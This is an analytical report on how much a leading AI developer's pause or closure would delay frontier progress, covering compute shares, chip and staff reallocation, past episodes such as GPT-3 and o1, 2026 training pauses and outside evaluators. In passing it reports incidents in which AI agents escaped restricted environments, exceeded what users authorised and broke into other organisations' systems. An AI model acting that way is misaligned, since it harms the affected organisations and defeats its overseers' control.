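| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose what chips they have. Epoch estimates their compute from power capacity, spending and press reports, and acknowledges "some guesswork" in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because much of their compute serves advertising or cloud customers rather than their AI labs.

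Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a main estimate that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the time. The five developers therefore used somewhat less than 40% of the total, and Anthropic used about 7%. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and much else. If a leading lab closed, many buyers besides its closest rivals could want its chips.

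Developers also divide their computing differently between research and customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and training in 2025 and half for customers. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

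AI companies spend only a small part of their research budgets on training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% on this in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. A follower that can see what worked may skip some of this, but it would have to pay for more experiments if the leader disappeared. The Chinese company MiniMax spent about 23% on final training, which is consistent with skipping experiments, but Z.ai, also Chinese, spent only 12%. With data from only three companies, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

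### Whether the chips would move

AI developers have already given rivals access to their chips. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips that had been part of xAI's own fleet. Epoch AI estimates that its capacity is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what xAI had been using at the end of 2025. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* recalls that Elon Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" three months before the announcement, but his dislike of the company evidently didn't prevent the deal.

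Anthropic's rent for computing has grown quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put it at $1.25 billion a month in May, and later agreements raise it to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December. The total of $120.5 billion is a maximum, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the initial terms end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic closed now, SpaceXAI could have the machines back by about the middle of 2027. It could also take them back if Anthropic had only paused and wanted to keep them idle.

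Anthropic's contracts with its other large suppliers are much harder to leave. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can cancel only if the supplier breaks the contract. During a pause, these terms would help Anthropic keep the chips away from its rivals, as long as it kept paying.

If Anthropic closed, the chips it rents would stay with their owners. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers also compete with it through their own models. Google could therefore give its returned chips to DeepMind without finding another customer. Other owners would probably find customers soon. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%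 between the start of 2026 and May, and Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve.

A paused lab can afford to leave its research chips idle if its customers stay. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. After paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing, it had about $10.8 billion left, almost $5 billion more than it spent on research computing. Leaving chips idle would be harder to afford later, because Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is one and a half times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

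Anthropic could use the chips for safety research or sell the capacity to customers it has been unable to serve. Rivals would get no extra chips in either case, and would also lose revenue if Anthropic served more customers.

### Three labs with equal numbers of chips

Suppose three labs, A, B and C, have equal numbers of chips. A is three months ahead of B and C, which are level, and then A stops for good. Gan's assumption that a lab needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast gives a rough idea of how much B and C would gain from A's chips.

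If A keeps its chips, B and C continue at the same speed and the frontier stays three months late. If A closes and B and C split all of its chips, each has 50% more and goes about 22% faster. If other buyers take three-fifths of A's chips, B and C each have 20% more and go about 10% faster.

| What happens to A's chips | Delay to the level where A stopped | Delay to the level A would have reached in a year | Delay to the level A would have reached in two years |
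|---|---|---|---|
| A holds them or uses them for safety research | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| B and C get two-fifths | 2.7 months | 1.7 months | 0.6 months |
| B and C get all of them | 2.4 months | 0.2 months | 2 months early |

A's chips hardly change the delay at first, because B and C need time to use them, but after two years the difference is large. In the last row, the frontier ends up further ahead than if A had never closed, because three labs that were repeating one another's work have become two better-equipped ones. That result would be weaker if the labs tried different ideas, because the field would then also lose some discoveries when A closed.

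A's customers don't change the calculation much. They would move to B and C, where serving them would take up the chips that had served them at A. If all three labs divided their chips between research and customers in the same proportion, and the customers split evenly, B and C would still have 50% more chips for research.

### Where the researchers would go

Many of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees do not do research, so very few people have trained a frontier model. But labs absorb newcomers quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, at least half of a lab's staff have been there for less than a year. A rival of Anthropic's size that was doubling its staff could hire all of Anthropic's employees without hiring faster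 than it had planned.

Anthropic shows that a small group of departing staff can carry enough knowledge out of the leading lab to overtake it. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, as Vox reported, and they started the company in 2021. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 in early 2024. This took about three years and a great deal of outside investment.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow him to Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing and held a licence to its technology, so they would have had familiar machines to work on. Altman returned within days, and nobody had to move. The letter was partly a bargaining move, and some signatories might have stayed or gone elsewhere. Still, the episode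 suggests that if a lab closed, most of its staff could find jobs together at another company within days.

The employees were trying to keep their team together under the same chief executive. But staff at a lab that closed because it thought its work was too dangerous might be less willing to resume that work for a competitor. After all, more than 1,100 frontier-lab employees signed the July statement in favour of pacing AI development.

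Recruiting individuals seems to bring slower results. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025 and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". About a year later, Meta's best model was still roughly six months behind the frontier. Meta might have been further behind without these hires, and new staff need time to build a model, but money, chips and well-known researchers did not put it in front within a year.

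The opposite happened at xAI. All eleven people who founded the company with Musk in 2023 had left by 2026. In the year to August 2026, its models fell from almost level with OpenAI's best to five or six months behind on Epoch's index, even though it had kept its chips until that spring. Losing so many senior people probably hurt the company. But some may have left because it was already falling behind, and it had the fewest chips of the five developers in Epoch's estimates. The decline looks smaller on the Artificial Analysis index.

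Economists have cleaner evidence from the life sciences on the effect of losing leading researchers. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. The deaths had nothing to do with how well the academics' fields were going, so the comparison avoids the doubt about xAI. The quality-adjusted publication rates of the academics' co-authors fell by 5% to 8% compared with those of similar scientists whose eminent co-author had lived, and did not recover. The loss was greater for co-authors who worked on closely related ideas, while working in the same place made less difference.

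A later study by Azoulay and colleagues, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found an effect in the other direction. After a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Losing a dominant figure can evidently make room for other approaches.

Neither result applies directly to AI companies. A scientist's unwritten ideas are lost when they die, but the staff of a closed lab would still have theirs and might take them to a rival. Rival companies also aren't co-authors, and they already hide much of their work from one another. The 5% to 8% is therefore at best a rough guide to how much rivals would slow down without the leader's ideas. But a closure would also remove thousands of people from a team at once, and studies of single deaths can't measure the effect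 of that.

### Whether chips can replace researchers

If chips can substitute for researchers, a rival that gets the machines of a lab that has shut down, but not its staff, will gain a lot. If research needs chips and researchers in fixed proportions, the machines will be of little use until the rival hires people to run experiments on them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this. They write a lab's research effort, *F*, as a function of research compute, *K*, and researchers, *L*:

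*F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here *γ* is the weight on compute, and *σ* measures how easily one input replaces the other. When *σ* is above 1, a lab can at least partly make up for missing staff with more chips. When it is close to 0, the scarcer input sets the limit.

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so Whitfill and Wu looked at how far labs had responded by using more compute per employee. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic version gave a *σ* of 2.58, which means that chips replace researchers easily. Because larger models need larger experiments, they then counted how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run instead of how much compute it had, and got a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable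 from zero, which would mean that chips can't replace researchers at all.

In the three-lab example, with equal weights on chips and staff, if B gets half of A's chips and none of its people, its research effort rises by 24% if *σ* is 2.58 and not at all if *σ* is close to zero. Gan's rule, which gave 22%, is near the top of that range. If B also gets half of A's staff, its effort rises by 50% whatever *σ* is. So if the lower estimate of *σ* is right, A's researchers could prevent most of the reallocation by not joining B or C.

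We can't tell from the data which estimate is better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab spent a third as much on it as on training each year. Denain and Wu's later work suggests that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs, although the two definitions of training may differ. The estimates still hold if the true ratio was different but stayed constant, but they could be badly wrong if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

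AI systems are now doing some of the research themselves, which may make human researchers either more or less valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes better efficiency, which gets more AI research out of each chip, from better capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement one another, so when AI does more work on some of them, a lab is left waiting for people to finish the others. Efficiency alone therefore makes a fixed group of researchers more of a bottleneck, while capability gradually removes it.

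The last tasks to be automated may be those that depend on judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. A lab's few best people could then become harder to replace than ever, even if most of its staff did not.

If AI eventually takes over nearly all research, a lab's workforce will depend mainly on how many chips it has. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. If a lab closed, rivals that took over its chips could run more AI researchers on them and would no longer need to recruit its staff.

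But those AI researchers would be only as good as the rivals' own models. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised research productivity by about 9%. A leader whose internal models were two points better than its rivals' would therefore be about 19% more productive. With otherwise equal resources, its rivals would take more than 14 months to make the progress it makes in a year, which would lengthen the delay if such a leader stopped.

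### Adding up the gains and losses

If all of Anthropic's chips had gone to the other four developers in Epoch's table at the end of 2025, those developers would have had 24% more than their combined total of about 4.9 million H100s. By Gan's rule, they would have progressed about 11% faster. If the chips had instead spread across the whole market in proportion to existing use, everyone would have had 8% more and progressed about 4% faster.

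The table uses the 5% to 8% from *Superstar Extinction* for the loss of Anthropic's ideas. It shows, assuming a two-month lead, how much later the frontier would reach the level Anthropic would have reached after a year.

| What Anthropic does | Delay after a year |
|---|---|
| Pauses for longer than a year and keeps its chips and staff | 2.7 to 3.2 months |
| Closes, and its chips spread across the market | 2.2 to 2.6 months |
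| Closes, and its chips go to the other four developers | 1.2 to 1.7 months |
| Closes, and its chips and staff all go to the other four | Almost none |

The last row is extreme because it requires every researcher to join a rival and be as productive there from the first day as they were at Anthropic. All four rows depend on a figure borrowed from biology and a rule of thumb about compute, and they leave out the months that contracts and hiring would take. If rivals lost more than 8% of their speed without Anthropic's ideas, every delay would be longer.

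Under these assumptions, Anthropic would delay the frontier longer by pausing than by closing. A long pause by a developer could therefore affect timing significantly even if its leaving the field would change little. Whether the developer could keep its chips and staff through such a pause depends on whether its customers would wait, the terms of its leases, and how many of its researchers would rather train models elsewhere.

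## What happened when a leading developer held back

No leading AI developer has yet stopped for long enough to show how the field would progress without it. The nearest evidence comes from a few episodes in which a leader withheld a model or method, or paused part of its training for a few weeks. A natural experiment is an event that changes things for one party but not for others, so that comparing them can stand in for a controlled test. These episodes are poor natural experiments because the leader usually continued its research, and its reasons for holding back often worried its rivals too.

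### How long others took to match GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model about ten times larger than any comparable model before it. The paper described how OpenAI had built the model. But the company kept the model on its own servers and let outsiders use it only through a service it controlled, so anyone else who wanted their own version had to train one.

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), a study published by the research group Rethink Priorities, traced nine GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself. By its dates, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. People who wanted to download an equally good model waited 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B was also the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately.

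Only the fastest follower matters for the frontier, so the relevant figure is seven months. Outsiders could not have known this at the time, because DeepMind had Gopher by December 2020 but published nothing about it for another year. Throughout 2021, OpenAI's lead looked much longer than it was. Other companies that published little may also have matched GPT-3 without outsiders noticing.

Cottier found in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) that chips were the main obstacle for followers, while free software tools and the publicity around GPT-3 sped them up. Cottier's *The replication and emulation of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the cost of copying the model fell considerably within two years, because chips became better value and researchers published more of what they knew. Even so, only well-funded companies and partnerships managed to copy it.

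The finding about publicity suggests that without OpenAI the frontier might have been delayed by more than seven months, because GPT-3's fame may have persuaded other companies to pay for very large models. But others were already building larger models. In February 2020, three months before OpenAI's paper, Microsoft had announced a language model with 17 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). GPT-3 had 175 billion. A company that had reached 17 billion would probably have tried 175 billion eventually, though it might have hesitated to spend the money without proof that the result would be worth it.

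### How long others took to match o1

Followers moved faster after OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek put a preview of a similar model online ten weeks later, Alibaba followed within days, and Google followed in December. DeepSeek released its finished model, R1, in January 2025, on the same day that Moonshot published its own reasoning model.

The case that DeepSeek would have built R1 even without o1 is stronger than the similar case for GPT-3. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a model for correct answers. It had published that algorithm in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it had the main tool before OpenAI showed what such a tool could do.

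But DeepSeek hadn't yet used it on anything like that scale. When OpenAI announced o1, it said the model's results kept improving with longer training and more time to think. That would be very useful to a lab with limited chips and a dozen promising ideas. OpenAI probably saved its rivals months of deciding which idea to pursue, even if it didn't give them the method.

The dates alone can't show whether other labs needed OpenAI's example. Several labs arrived at the idea within a few months, which suggests that anyone could have developed it and that the field would have lost little without OpenAI. But they all arrived after o1, as they would have if they had been copying it.

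This took less time than matching GPT-3, perhaps because following cost less. DeepSeek later said it had spent $294,000 on the extra training that turned its existing V3 model into R1. V3 had cost far more, but several labs already had a comparable model to start from. A developer whose lead is a method like this one can expect to lose it quickly, whereas in 2020 a follower needed the chips for an enormous new model as well as the method.

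### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts. In May the institute reported the same result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale. Judged by this test, Anthropic's restriction kept the capability from the public for a few weeks.

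A model that succeeds in three of only ten attempts could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. OpenAI must also have been well advanced with GPT-5.5 when Anthropic made its decision, so the episode is evidence of how close a rival already was, not of how a rival would respond.

Anthropic kept improving Mythos throughout. A later checkpoint, a version saved further on in training, completed the attack in six of ten attempts, although if the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. The restriction probably didn't slow progress at the frontier at all, since Anthropic kept using the model in its own research. It may still have done some good if the organisations with early access used those weeks to find and fix flaws.

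Since June, Anthropic has offered its top model in a public version, Fable, and a restricted version, Mythos. TecAdmin reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on biology and computer security, and that Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has verified. So the company moved from withholding a model to withholding only the version with fewer safeguards, which loses it far fewer sales.

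Rivals now restrict access in similar ways. Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend computer systems before anyone else, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) likened this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. OpenAI vets the customers for its most capable security model. Each company would have faced public anger if criminals had used its newest model in a serious attack, so each might have chosen staggered releases independently. Still, this restraint has spread among the leaders within a few months, without a law or an agreement.

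### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic have also briefly paused training itself. The table lists the main cases in 2026 when either company held back training or cancelled a release.

| Began | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Who led meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | Two weeks, but until 28 August for its largest planned run | Anthropic |
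| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI and Anthropic, roughly level |
| Late September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released | Until a successor came out on 17 November | Anthropic, then briefly Google, then Anthropic |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic when the delay began |

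Anthropic's November delay was a precaution. The other decisions followed incidents or tests in which AI agents had escaped restricted environments or done more than their users had authorised.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI was about to take the lead, but Anthropic had the best released model at the time, so an outsider would have placed OpenAI second and concluded that its pause would not delay the frontier. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run, and the model immediately ranked first on Epoch AI's index.

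If the pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the public also waited two extra weeks for a model that good, because no rival released one until Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI could have finished most of Astra's training before it paused. Either way, OpenAI stayed ahead, as the simple model predicts when a pause is shorter than the company's lead.

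The September pause was shorter but broader. For 11 days, OpenAI stopped training its frontier models and also suspended internal use of them, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into this pause. Anthropic can't have been exploiting OpenAI's absence, because training and testing such a model takes months. For the same reason, the releases of October and November are almost no evidence of whether rivals sped up or slowed down when OpenAI paused. Any change in their research would show up in models released in 2027, and by then so much else will have changed that the effect of the pause may be impossible to identify.

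### Giving up a release

OpenAI lost more visible ground by scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the next Astra came nearly two months later. In the meantime, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model. On 27 October, OpenAI was only a point behind Anthropic on Artificial Analysis's index (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place by one point, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed Carbon in November.

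For about a week, OpenAI's best released model was eight points behind. GPT-6.2 Astra cut the gap to three on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Astra came first on a separate test of professional work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, though it was poor at software engineering.

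OpenAI, a leading developer, gave up a flagship release and was back at or near the front of the field within two months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how good GPT-6.1 Astra was, so the company may have lost a month in first place by not releasing it, or nothing at all. OpenAI had also resumed training on 1 October and could apply whatever it had learned from the scrapped model to the next one.

The flagship releases in November came only two months after the leaders of all three labs had spoken in favour of a slower pace. They may have meant a slower pace for future, more dangerous models, as Anthropic said it did, but the release dates alone showed no sign of a slowdown.

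### A pause by the company in front

Developers say that stopping alone achieves little, and Anthropic's November delay comes closest to that case. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from enormous amounts of data. It will now begin in January at the earliest. No incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. It held first place on the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and it did not ask its rivals to do the same first.

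*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". That fairly describes the risk to Anthropic's position. If Anthropic is three weeks ahead of its closest rival, the pause will delay the next level of capability by three weeks, and the rival will reach it first. If Anthropic is two months ahead, the pause will delay that level by six weeks, and Anthropic will still reach it first, by about two weeks.

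These figures assume that Anthropic's progress stops completely for six weeks. In fact, smaller experiments are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Other changes could make the slowdown longer. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to working on safety, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. If they stay there after January, the company will have fewer people working on capabilities. Amodei also said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by then.

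In future, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research the next ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This delay would recur with every model. Suppose the company finishes a better model every eight weeks, and each makes its researchers about 19% more productive, the figure used earlier for a two-point advantage on Epoch's index. The researchers would then spend a quarter of their time with the older model and get about 4% less done, or lose roughly two weeks of progress over a year.

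Scripps News reported that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays", but he did not put a figure on them. Because the company has stopped both a training run and new releases, it will be hard to tell later which cost it more.

Amodei has not changed his mind about longer stops. In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", repeated his warning about authoritarian states, and said he believed companies could build AI safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he added. Unlike most of what Anthropic has said on the subject, that condition doesn't depend on competitors. If the company takes it seriously, it thinks it should stop in some circumstances even though its rivals would go on.

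A few hours after the announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reported. Proposing such limits does not delay any training run, though the limits might matter a great deal one day. If OpenAI and Google keep to their schedules, Anthropic may lose its leading position during the winter. That would support Anthropic's prediction about what happens to a company that pauses alone, but it would not show that the frontier had advanced as soon as it would have without the pause.

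### The promise on outside evaluators

The clearest case of one developer's example changing what another did began at 10 a.m. on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published the essay containing Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Musk endorsed the essay at 11 a.m., Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman called the proposal on evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed working through.

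The essay probably helped prompt the reply, which came within two and a half hours. But OpenAI was also under pressure and had already begun to change course. The day before, Altman had said in an interview that the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Anthropic delivered its part on 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public.

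Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, which Anthropic named first, already had a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such ties. Days before the METR announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in them.

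OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, more than two months after Altman's promise. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company looking for signs that its models try to undermine their own safety controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed.

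These investigations are substantial, but the groups have less access than an employee would. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

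In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger referred to earlier as thezvi, approved of the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied to its critics that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet, that its evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

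It is also unclear how much of the programme OpenAI owes to Anthropic's example. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord of late September, in which leading developers agreed to independent assessments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. California had also just sued the company over its safety record. Amodei's essay probably prompted Altman's promise the same day, but OpenAI had other reasons to carry out some version of it in November.

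### Whether a rival that copies a promise would copy a pause

Evaluators, like safety policies, are much easier for a rival to copy than a pause. If OpenAI took two months to deliver part of a fairly easy promise, Anthropic has little reason to expect it to match a long, expensive pause just because Anthropic pauses first.

Pausing also differs from admitting outside evaluators in how much a company must disclose. The main difficulty with evaluators was secrecy, because information relevant to a model's risks may also be a trade secret. A company can pause without revealing its secrets, at least until its rivals ask for proof. OpenAI has been more willing to stop training for a week or two than to let outsiders read its internal messages. It paused in August and again in September without waiting for anyone to join it.

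Altman said in September that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He expected monitoring and making a careful safety case for each model to slow it down. A rival that shares this view might match the security work that caused Anthropic's November delay, and lose several weeks doing it, even if it never agreed to a pause.

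OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in August, but this is weak evidence that one developer's pause leads another to pause. Both had just discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so each had its own reasons to stop and look for the cause. If OpenAI delays a training run this winter without an incident of its own, that will be better evidence.

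## What experts expect if one developer stopped

Forecasts of how the field would respond if a leading developer stopped for a long time are based on judgement, and they range from a slight slowdown to a delay of several years. Much of that range exists because some people imagine one company stopping, while others imagine a few leading labs or every company in the United States doing so.

### If every American company stopped

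The most specific forecast is for a whole country stopping rather than one developer. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in early August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the lead because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered.

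These figures imply a large drop in China's speed. At its current pace, China would close a gap of four to eight months in the same amount of time. If it took twelve months instead, its pace would be one third to two thirds of what it is now.

The group doesn't say how fast China would go after catching up. If the slower pace continued, China would need another 18 to 36 months to make the progress the Americans would have made in one year. The frontier would then reach that point one and a half to three years late. China might regain some speed by putting more people and chips into original research. But it could also slow down further, because the American models already on sale, which it could copy during the first year, would no longer help once it caught up.

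The estimate of the current gap fits Epoch's index, on which the best Chinese models were about four to six months behind in August. The one-year estimate has no such check. The group published no calculation for it and spent less than a week on the whole document. Gan uses the one-year estimate in his model but doesn't test it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could spend the year on safety, provided that it sped up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. In an example the group calls highly uncertain, careful regulation cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the country ahead. The group also doubts that racing would protect the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so China might get the most advanced systems soon after their developers do. If American companies improved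 their security while they slowed down, they could even end up further ahead.

### Why one company's stop would be different

Anthropic's closest rivals, OpenAI and Google, are probably at most a couple of months behind. They also discover many of their own methods, so they would lose less speed if Anthropic alone stopped than Chinese companies would if the whole American industry stopped. If the nearest rival were two months behind and lost a tenth of its speed, it would catch up in about 2.2 months. Even if it lost a third, as in the mildest version of the China forecast, it would need only three months.

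Chips and staff would also move more easily than in a national halt. The simplest national halt that the AI Futures Project proposes would make every American company use all its computing power to serve customers, so nobody could use a rival's chips for research. If only one company stopped, its domestic rivals could rent its old chips, and its researchers could change employers without leaving the country. Chinese companies could keep copying OpenAI and Google.

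A year is therefore far too long an estimate of how soon a rival would catch up with one American company. It is a better estimate of the time that company might gain if its pause persuaded all the others to stop.

Some critics of the labs expect much more from a joint stop. One has guessed that advanced AI might arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all gave up, because everyone else either follows them or pursues dead ends. A slowdown in China could produce the low end of that range. At a third of its former pace, China would take seven years, including a year of catching up, to make the progress that American companies would have made in two, a delay of five years. At two thirds of its former pace, the delay would be two years. But the five-year delay requires the slower pace to last for years, and xAI and Meta would still be working if only those three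 labs had stopped.

### An insider's case against pausing alone

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case by anyone at a leading developer against one developer pausing alone. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He then led the rewrite that removed the pledge to pause from Anthropic's policy. He is married to the company's president and says he isn't a neutral party.

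In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky said that AI progress would slow if Anthropic dropped out, mostly because fewer people would be working on it. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" even if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, since other people would take the investment and much of the talent. He didn't say how many months "slight" meant. He would welcome slower progress, other things being equal, but he thought losing the careful people would make the overall result worse.

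Karnofsky thinks too many AI companies don't want to slow down at all. This is his main disagreement with people who favour a pause, who often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each company would like to slow down but is afraid to do it alone. He thinks some companies don't believe in the danger, and others may accept it for a chance at enormous success. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, these companies would be delighted, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to recruit ambitious researchers.

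In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) argued that a company may lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in that position over biological risks for more than nine months. Karnofsky expected that a company which stopped in this "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money. He also thought that a company is more believable when it proposes ending the race while it is ahead.

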